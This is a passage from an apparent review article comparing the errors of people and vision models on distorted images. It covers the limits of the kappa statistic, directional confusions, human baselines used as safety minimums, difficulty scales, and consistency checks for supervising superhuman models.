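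Part of this split may be arithmetic. Two observers with different accuracies can't have a kappa of 1, because the better one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. They can agree on at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the images. If a person recognises 50% of the images and a model 90%, they can agree on at most 60%. Chance agreement is 50%, so the highest possible kappa is

(0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

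Improving a model raises the upper limit on kappa while people are more accurate, because the model moves closer to human accuracy, but lowers it once the model is more accurate than people. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can therefore look less human-like only because it is more accurate. They recommend testing on a set of images of which people recognise half, because kappa then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy.

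The limit on kappa doesn't fully explain Noisy Student's score. At the average accuracies of 83% for the network and 73% for people, kappa could be as high as 0.71. The limit would have been lower in conditions where the network's lead was larger.

Training images may explain more of the similarity between networks than architecture does. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but were trained on the same photographs, had a kappa of 0.74. ResNet-50 and a copy of it trained on stylised images had a kappa of only 0.44. On stylised images, the two figures were 0.56 and 0.09. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, which are features that often appear with a label in those photographs but aren't part of the object, such as water behind a fish. People have learned from other experience and would not share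 these shortcuts. On silhouettes, however, the two kappas were almost equal (0.71 and 0.67), so shared training images can't account for all the similarity between networks.

### Low values on LAION-C

On LAION-C, the 2025 test with invented distortions, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues noted that older models had shown the same range on the 2021 images. They concluded that newer models had become more accurate but no more human-like, and that these models recognise images using strategies people don't use.

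The conclusion is plausible, but the low kappa values are weaker evidence for it than they seem. On Luminance Checkerboard, EVA-G, the best model, scored 97.2% and the average person scored 53.1%. At those accuracies, kappa can't exceed 0.06, even if EVA-G fails only on images that the person also gets wrong. On Geometric Shapes, where EVA-G scored 81.0% and people averaged 34.3%, the limit is 0.22. A low kappa on these two distortions therefore mostly reflects EVA-G's much higher accuracy. Mosaic and Glitched are better tests of strategy, because EVA-G and the average person were about equally accurate on them.

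### Silhouettes, where some models now err like people

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from the set used in 2021 and compared the models' answers with those recorded from ten people. Nine of the 34 models that were more accurate than people are image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those features, using the other 80 silhouettes in the set as labelled examples. The other 25 models answered a written question without labelled examples.

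| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

The first four models in the table reached the average consistency between two people. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people fell short, with a median of 78% of the human value. Accuracy was a poor guide to how human-like a model's errors were (rank correlation 0.38). Newer versions were not reliably more human-like, as Claude Opus 4.7 was far less consistent with people than Opus 4.6.

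Many of these differences are uncertain because the test has only 80 images. The confidence intervals for accuracy typically extend about nine points in each direction, and only about a dozen models have an interval entirely above the human score. Of the four models with human-like errors, only GPT-5.4 Pro is in that group, which makes it the clearest case of a model that beats people while failing on the same images. However, its score excludes six of the 80 silhouettes, for which it gave no usable answer.

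The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.589 includes the human average, so the score doesn't show that the model is more typical than the average participant. The most typical participant had a kappa of 0.616 when compared with the other nine.

These models also tended to give the same wrong answers as people. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the most common human answer on 81.2% of the silhouettes but got 77.5% right, so it must have repeated some common human mistakes. SigLIP, by contrast, matched the most common human answer on 75.0%, though it got 83.8% right.

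### How far can kappa be trusted?

Kappa is unstable when observers make few errors. If two observers each miss 4 of 80 images and share no errors, kappa is −0.05. One shared error raises it to 0.21, and two raise it to 0.47. One image can therefore change kappa by more than the difference between Noisy Student and CLIP in 2021.

Estimates of kappa are also too low on average when accuracy is near perfect. If only one observer makes errors, kappa is zero no matter how many there are, and in a small sample this can happen by luck. If neither makes an error, kappa is undefined. Kappa will therefore become less informative on any test that models nearly solve.

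Klein and colleagues measured the uncertainty in kappa by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa. They did this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Even with 400 images, the interval in their simulations was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in 2021. *Beyond accuracy* had described how to calculate confidence intervals, but several later studies, including the LAION-C study, reported kappa without them.

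The 2021 averages combine many conditions, so they are more precise than the result for any single condition. Klein and colleagues re-analysed them and judged that the difference between people and machines is probably real, but that many of the differences between models are not statistically significant. The gap between Noisy Student (0.169) and ResNet-50 (0.208) is therefore weak evidence that Noisy Student's errors are less human-like. The safer conclusion is that an extra 27 points of accuracy brought no clear gain in error consistency.

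Comparisons with the human average need similar care. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their kappa can go higher than the kappa between a person and a much more accurate model. Kappa also varies widely between pairs of people, from 0.150 to 0.812 among the ten who judged the silhouettes. Most of the 2021 datasets had only four participants, who form six pairs. Resampling the images doesn't measure how much the average would change with other participants.

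### Which wrong answer?

Kappa doesn't account for which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a model calls it an oven, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both fail. On moderately hard images, several models came close to people on this measure, so their wrong answers resembled human ones. Pairs of people still scored higher on error consistency than every family of models on those images. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like, while whether convolutional networks or vision transformers were more human-like depended on the difficulty of the images.

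The direction of a confusion matters too. An observer might often mistake cats for dogs but rarely mistake dogs for cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured such asymmetries in the human and network answers from the 2018 experiments. Let C(i, j) be the share of images of category i that an observer labels j. The asymmetry between two categories is then

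|C(i, j) − C(j, i)|

If 20% of cat images are labelled "dog" and 5% of dog images are labelled "cat", the asymmetry is 0.15. Across the 120 possible pairs of the sixteen categories, people showed some asymmetry in 71%, with an average size of 0.042. The networks showed it in only 54%, but the average size was 0.141. The networks tended to put many images into a few categories, and these categories changed more from one distortion to another than they did for people.

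The three networks from the original study were about as accurate as people, so a difference in accuracy does not explain this result. The size of the asymmetries is stronger evidence than the number of affected pairs, because it also holds for each participant separately. The number of pairs depends partly on how many answers were collected, since even a tiny difference counts and more answers give more pairs a chance to show one.

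Training on distorted images did not reliably bring networks closer to people. The largest group of networks trained this way still had much stronger asymmetries than people. Networks that specialised in one distortion, or trained on a mixture of noise types, had an average asymmetry of 0.030 or less, below the human level, but showed it in fewer pairs than people did. Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 later models and found that no model family had the human pattern. Even a group that included CLIP and other models with high error consistency showed asymmetry in 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people when the team pooled the levels of each distortion. This may be partly because the newer models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer pairs with any confusion.

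### Can training make a model's errors more human-like?

Two studies from 2026 changed how models learn and then measured their errors. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, the researchers varied what a network learns while keeping its architecture and training images the same. Discriminative training teaches a network p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. Generative training teaches it p(x), how probable the image itself is. Together they give the probability of an image and its label:

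log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The researchers trained 11 networks with different weights on the discriminative and generative terms. Error consistency with people was highest when the weights were roughly equal and lower when training used only one term. This may be because a network can often predict a label from a patch of texture, but needs the overall shape to judge whether a whole image is plausible.

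Because the networks differed only in the mixture weights, this is better evidence about the effect of the training goal than comparisons between unrelated models. But the best mixture still made less human-like errors than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, two large image generators trained on far more data and with text. The best weight also differed between tests of human-likeness, so no single mixture was the most human-like on all of them.

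Blur may explain some of the advantage of generative models. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that blurring the input of an ordinary discriminative network reproduces part of that advantage. Imagen's small input images lose fine detail in much the same way.

A more direct method is to train a model on people's answers, including their mistakes. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) trained four small vision-language models this way, using the data from the 2021 benchmark. If three of four participants called a bear a dog, the model learned to give "dog" a probability of 75%. Other copies of the models learned only the correct labels. Hou then tested both kinds on ImageNet16H, a separate experiment with 145 participants, leaving out photographs the models had trained on.

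When a participant was wrong, models trained on human answers gave the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than models trained on correct labels. So people's mistakes are regular enough for a model to learn something about them that applies to new images and new people. The gain is small, though, and the models trained on correct labels predicted people's answers better overall in 29 of 36 comparisons, with the other seven inconclusive. The models trained on human answers did worse mainly on images that every participant had recognised, where the correct label is also the best prediction of what people say.

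Hou also trained models on human answers shuffled among images of the same category and distortion. On held-out distortions from the 2021 benchmark, models trained on the unshuffled answers predicted people's choices better in all 18 comparisons. They had therefore learned something about particular images, beyond general habits such as mistaking bears for dogs. This advantage mostly disappeared on ImageNet16H.

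### What different mistakes mean for safety

A model that fails on images people find easy is hard to supervise. Someone who checks a model's answers only when a picture looks difficult would miss exactly these failures. Kappa doesn't show how common they are, but observed consistency and the two accuracies do. The share of images that only the model gets wrong is

(1 − observed consistency + human accuracy − model accuracy) / 2

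With human accuracy at 72.5%, midway between the two published figures, the 2021 results give:

| | Only the model is wrong | Only the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 7% | 17% |
| CLIP | 13% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 25% | 8% |

Noisy Student failed on about 7 images in a hundred that a typical participant recognised in a fifth of a second, and these made up about four in ten of its errors. ResNet-50 failed on 25 such images in a hundred and CLIP on 13, although both had higher error consistency (kappa) with people. A higher kappa therefore does not guarantee fewer surprising failures. Of the three, Noisy Student would have been the safest to rely on for these images.

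Different mistakes can be useful when a person and a model check each other. If both are right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of images. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many. The benefit depends on the person judging each image before seeing the model's answer, and on someone rechecking the images where the two disagree. A second network may be a poorer check than a person, because networks trained on similar photographs tend to make the same mistakes.

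The concentrated errors that Caglar and colleagues found create another risk. If fog or sensor noise makes a classifier assign many different objects to one category, it can keep making the same error for as long as the conditions last. Engineers can't guard against this by watching a single label, because that category changes with the kind of distortion. They would need to check which categories the classifier confuses under each kind of distortion, as well as its average accuracy.

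Making models err more like people would not remove these risks. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* points out, such models can also inherit people's biases and overconfidence. Human-like errors matter most when a model stands in for a person. Designers already use vision models to judge whether readers will understand a chart, but Athreya and Malladi caution against assuming that these models see charts as readers do. In their tests, a model that grouped shapes or colours much as people do on one task could differ sharply from people on another, so they recommend checking each model on the specific task before using it in place of people.

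## What can human perception still be a benchmark for?

Models have passed human accuracy on many laboratory distortions, so it is no longer a useful target there. Human perception still has four other uses: supplying the correct labels, setting a minimum standard for safety, showing how difficult an image is, and providing the behaviour that models of human sight are meant to match. Most of these don't depend on people being more accurate than models. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) drew part of this distinction by separating tests of "human-level" accuracy from studies of which aspects of perception people and machines share.

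### A score to reach

Gains in a model's accuracy bring it closer to human accuracy only until the model overtakes people, after which further gains widen the gap. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that better performance on LAION-C now indicates "super-human (in other words, less human-like) vision models".

Some of this follows from arithmetic, because a model far more accurate than people must be right on many images they get wrong. But the conclusion applies only where models are already ahead. On Mosaic and Glitched, people still did better than most models, so a higher score would usually bring a model closer to people. A more accurate model can also make human-like mistakes on the images it still gets wrong, as GPT-5.4 Pro did on silhouettes.

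*When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* (Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with noise that affects only certain spatial frequencies, which range from coarse outlines to fine detail. Many recent models beat people on such images. Earlier research had found that people rely on a band of frequencies one octave wide, while networks use a wider band, so a network may do well by using detail that people ignore. The paper concludes that current benchmarks don't fully measure human vision and calls for datasets based on vision science. It also suggests that such models could help people in difficult viewing conditions, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the models see as people do.

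### Where the correct labels come from

People can use LAION-C to grade a model on images they can't recognise themselves, because each label describes the original photograph and stays the same however much the distortion hides. Li and colleagues started with labelled ImageNet photographs, removed any that were ambiguous or required specific cultural knowledge, and then added the distortions.

The labels still come from people who had a clear view and plenty of time. The participants in the experiment had a much worse view than the labellers, so a model that outperforms them gives no reason to doubt the labels.

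This method gives the wrong label when an alteration changes what a picture shows, as some adversarial examples do. If a distortion removes every trace of the object, the label is still correct, but no observer could work it out from the image. The method also can't label the many images that have no clean original. The label for a photograph taken in fog has to come from someone looking at the same photograph or from someone who knows what was there. ObjectNet's photographers knew what was in their pictures because they had placed the objects themselves.

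Mistakes in the original labels matter more as models improve, because a correct prediction can be scored as an error. Experts found many such cases among ViT-3B's apparent errors on ImageNet.

For some images, the best answer may be that nobody can tell. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 900 images, using ten categories made up of humans and nine kinds of animal. Some images clearly show one of the ten, and a model should name it. Others show something else, such as a donkey or a creature that is half elephant and half zebra, and a model should decline to answer. The remaining 200 are cropped or distorted to varying degrees. For each of these, the researchers collected 134 human answers and used the whole distribution as the label, including the share of people who declined to answer.

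They compare this distribution p with the model's distribution q using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common:

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

Suppose 60% of people call a blurred picture a zebra and 40% decline to answer. A model that gives "zebra" a probability of 100% has a distance of √(1 − √0.6), or about 0.47, from the human responses. A model that gives "zebra" a probability of 60% and declining a probability of 40% has a distance of 0.

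The model that is certain gets the worse score even though the picture shows a zebra. That is reasonable if the model is overconfident and would have been just as certain about a blurred donkey. But if it can reliably identify zebras in pictures this blurred, it gets a worse score for having better vision. Lee and colleagues treat similarity to people as a proxy for safe behaviour, but it becomes a weaker proxy for distorted images as models overtake people. The proxy still works for the donkey, because none of the ten answers is right however well the model sees.

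### A minimum standard for safety

People drive cars and inspect machinery by sight, so a system that takes over such a task should at least cope with whatever people can see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a requirement that software can check. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's decisions either.

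Hu and colleagues first used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to select eight image changes that could cause accidents: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

They then needed a common measure of how much each change affects an image. The settings of the software are a poor guide, because brightening a dark photograph can make objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can hide them. Hu and colleagues instead used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. For a visible change that makes the image worse, the visual change is

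Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

It is 0 for a change that people can't see or that improves the image, and 1 when no visual information is left.

About 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the original photographs. For frost, this point was a Δᵥ of 0.84. A model must therefore be at least as accurate on frosted photographs up to that point as on the originals.

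A second requirement concerns consistency, meaning how often an answer stays the same after the change. Engineers can check consistency without knowing the correct labels, which is useful once a system is in operation. For frost, the requirement applies up to a Δᵥ of 0.91.

To pass the accuracy requirement, a model has to show with 95% confidence that it loses nothing. If d is the estimated loss of accuracy and s its standard error, the condition is

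d + 1.645s ≤ 0

On photographs with Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 had a d of 0.0045 and an s of 0.0061, which together give 0.0145, so the model failed. None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at this level of confidence.

That result sounds worse than it is. ResNet-50's estimated drop was less than half a percentage point and smaller than its standard error, so there may have been no drop at all. The best ImageNet model on frost fell only from 99.74% to 99.54%. Some models trained on the tiny CIFAR-10 images did much worse, and one lost eight points when the contrast changed. It is sensible for a safety test to put the burden of proof on the model, but failing such a test doesn't prove that a model is unsafe.

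The requirement is also weaker than it sounds in some ways. It compares a model with its own accuracy on clear photographs, so a poor model can pass by being equally poor on clear and altered photographs. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes despite getting only one photograph in three right both before and after the change. Engineers would need to set a separate minimum accuracy for clear photographs. The human limits come from people who saw each image for a fifth of a second, while a driver can often look for longer. VIF applies only to changes such as noise, blur and brightness, so the method can't set a limit for objects in unusual poses.

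### Can an average lead meet the standard?

A model can beat people on average and still miss things that everyone sees. Suppose a test has 600 lightly distorted images and 400 heavily distorted ones. Everyone recognises all of the lightly distorted images, but the average person recognises only 120 of the heavily distorted ones.

| | Number of images | Recognised by people | Recognised by the model |
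|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly distorted | 600 | 600 | 570 |
| Heavily distorted | 400 | 120 | 260 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 830 (83%) |

The model is 11 points ahead, about the same as Noisy Student's lead in 2021, yet it fails on 30 images that everyone recognises. Its success on heavily distorted images raises its average but does not prevent those failures. If one of them is a pedestrian in light rain, that failure would still matter even if the model can identify a bicycle in a blizzard.

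Hu and colleagues' accuracy requirement could miss this problem too, because it also relies on an average. If the model recognised 95% of the same 600 photographs before the distortion, it would have lost no accuracy.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, stop a model's leads from cancelling out its deficits by measuring them separately. Let h(v) be human accuracy and m(v) model accuracy at a visual change of v. The first index shows how fully the model covers human performance, and the second how far it exceeds it:

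HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv / ∫ h(v) dv

MRSI = ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv / ∫ m(v) dv

The integrals run from no visual change to complete loss of the image. In the invented example, suppose the lightly distorted images fill the first 60% of this range. People lead by 0.05 in accuracy there, so HMRI is 1 − (0.6 × 0.05)/0.72, or about 0.96. The model leads by 0.35 over the other 40%, so MRSI is (0.4 × 0.35)/0.83, or about 0.17. A model that is at least as accurate as people at every level has an HMRI of 1. This model scores lower, despite its large average lead, because people are more accurate on the lightly distorted images.

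Shen and colleagues tested 21 models on 14 distortions and collected about 70,000 answers from 7,718 people on distorted images. No model matched human accuracy over the full range of distortion, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the three best models beat people only at a Δᵥ above 0.85, when most of the visual information was gone. Those models would compare best with people on a test with many heavily distorted images. Noisy Student was not among the 21, so the study doesn't show whether it would have matched human accuracy over the full range.

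These indices still average over all images with the same amount of visual change. A stricter approach is to require that people succeed on each image. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a question only if three people, answering independently, all got it right. Its 2,876 questions involve tasks such as counting objects, tracing lines and reading text, and the images are not specifically OOD. The best of eight VLMs, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions, even though one correct answer in three attempts was enough. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting. One image contains a speech bubble with the misspelt word "cirto", which four leading models read as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts.

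Su and colleagues removed questions that were already easy for models, so the scores can't show how often models fail in everyday use. But a single failure on an image that everyone can recognise is enough to show that a model falls below a minimum standard. Three correct answers don't quite guarantee that everyone can solve a question, because a question that one person in ten would get wrong still has a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting three correct answers.

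### A scale of difficulty

Human perception can also be a benchmark for the relative difficulty of distortions. A blur setting of 5 can't be compared directly with a contrast of 5%, so Xu and colleagues put all distortions on one scale, Δ, calculated from the fall in human accuracy. They call Δ an OOD score, although it measures difficulty for people rather than an image's distance from a model's training data.

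On undistorted images, the logits of people's accuracies had a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89.5%, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If every participant recognised 70% of the images in some distorted condition, the logit would be ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The score for that condition would be

Δ = (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28 ≈ −4.6

Human accuracy in this condition is 4.6 standard deviations below normal. At 85% accuracy it would be 1.4 standard deviations below, and at the guessing rate of 6.25% it would be 17.3 below.

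Xu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divides the scores into groups, and four groups fitted best:

- The reference group contains undistorted images and those with distortions so mild that they hardly affect people.
- In the near-OOD group, accuracy falls moderately.
- In the far-OOD group, people do much worse but still recognise some objects.
- In the extreme-OOD group, people can only guess.

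The scale shows that distortions that look very different can be about equally hard. At certain strengths, eidolon distortion, high-pass filtering and blur reduced human accuracy by similar amounts. People's patterns of errors depended more on the difficulty of a condition (effect size 0.60) than on the type of distortion (0.16). Xu and colleagues point out that some of the similarity between easy conditions may be chance, because people make few errors on them.

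The scale uses only human answers, so it doesn't change when models overtake people, and it can show at what level of difficulty they do. But it is of little use for images beyond the human limit. Once people are guessing, every condition scores about −17, even if a model recognises most of the objects in one and none in another. Xu and colleagues leave out the extreme group when they compare errors, but anyone who wants to know how well a machine can see would have to keep those images and measure their difficulty in another way.

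The scale also has a limit at the easy end, since a hidden word that people read at a glance would score close to zero, however hard it is for a model. The units are somewhat uncertain because most conditions had only four participants and the spread comes from 28 scores.

### A target for models of human sight

Human behaviour remains a useful benchmark for models meant to explain human vision, however accurate machines become, because these models need to fail where people fail.

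The highest score to expect from such a model is the agreement between one person and another. Xu and colleagues divide the agreement between a model and people by the agreement among people in the same condition:

ρ = model–human agreement / human–human agreement

A ρ of 1 means the model is as similar to people as people are to each other. None of the 31 models in the study came close to 1 on average, though a few newer models have done so on silhouettes. Convolutional networks had a higher ρ than vision transformers on near-OOD images and a lower one on far-OOD images.

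Moderately difficult images are the most useful for such comparisons. On very easy images, people make too few errors to reveal a pattern. On moderately difficult ones, people tend to fail on the same images and often choose the same wrong answer, so something in the image must be misleading them. As the distortion gets stronger, errors vary more from person to person, so a model has less of a common pattern to reproduce. Where people hardly agree with each other, ρ also becomes unstable, because it involves dividing by a number close to zero.

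### What makes a human baseline sound?

All of these uses depend on how researchers measure human performance. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, observed that machine learning had no agreed standard for doing so. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a checklist for developers who report tests of AI models. Its subject is chemical and biological risks, but the requirements for human baselines apply equally well to vision:

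- Report how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. For a test of dog breeds, it matters whether they were dog experts.
- Report the human results, and justify any statistic that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. Comparing the best person with the best model, for example, needs a justification.
- Describe the conditions of the human test, including the resources people had, and any differences from the AI test. In vision, these include viewing time and whether people could zoom in.
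- If there is no human baseline, explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another point of reference.

HumanSightBench shows why differences in test conditions matter when comparing people with models. People could zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized versions, but the models had three attempts at each question.

The best choice of participants depends on what the baseline is for. A minimum standard for safety has to reflect what most people can see, so Shen and colleagues recruited thousands of people online and filtered out those who misunderstood the task. A study of human errors needs many answers from each person under controlled conditions, as in the Tübingen experiments.

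Researchers can sometimes reuse human data for similar distortions. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy curves did not differ significantly among four kinds of noise or among five kinds of blur. They suggest checking whether people can tell two distortions apart, which takes about five minutes, before repeating a full experiment of five and a half hours. Researchers still need to test models on each distortion separately, because on heavily distorted images models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although the two affected people about equally.

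Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a comparison even when the baseline is sound. Funke and colleagues warn that researchers tend to interpret a machine's behaviour in human terms, which can lead them to conclude that it solves the task as humans do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence of the opposite mistake, in which extra demands in a task hide an ability that a model has.

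### How can people check a system that sees more than they do?

In the laboratory, people can grade a model on unrecognisable images because they have the originals, but once the model is deployed, they often have only the distorted image. If the model reports a bicycle where a person sees only grey noise, the person can't tell whether the model is right. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system when the correct answer is hard or impossible for people to obtain.

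Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for answers that can't all be right. They use rules of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here P is a relation between inputs that people can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. If P holds but the model's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

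Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning in a position without pawns or castling, so if the program's ratings differ, people who could never beat it can still prove that it made a mistake. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. An algorithm that searched for the larger differences found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

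Fluri and colleagues did not test vision, but the method should work there too. A person who can't identify an object in a noisy photograph still knows that mirroring the photograph doesn't change what the object is. Hu and colleagues' consistency requirement is a check of this kind, since it compares a model's answers before and after a change that people tolerate.

Passing such a consistency check doesn't show that a model is right, since a network that labels every image "bottle" is perfectly consistent. In the study by Shen and colleagues, three models gave more consistent answers than people at every level of Gaussian noise, but none matched human accuracy over the whole range. The human standard for consistency was also too low. No participant saw both the original and the distorted version of a photograph, so the human figure reflects disagreements between people, while each model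 was compared only with itself.

A later, clearer view can sometimes provide the missing answer. Fluri and colleagues note that people can judge a chess program's play as a whole once the game is over. Similarly, engineers could compare what a car's vision system reported at a distance in fog with what its camera recorded a few seconds later at close range. They would learn how far to trust the system next time, but too late to correct the first decision.
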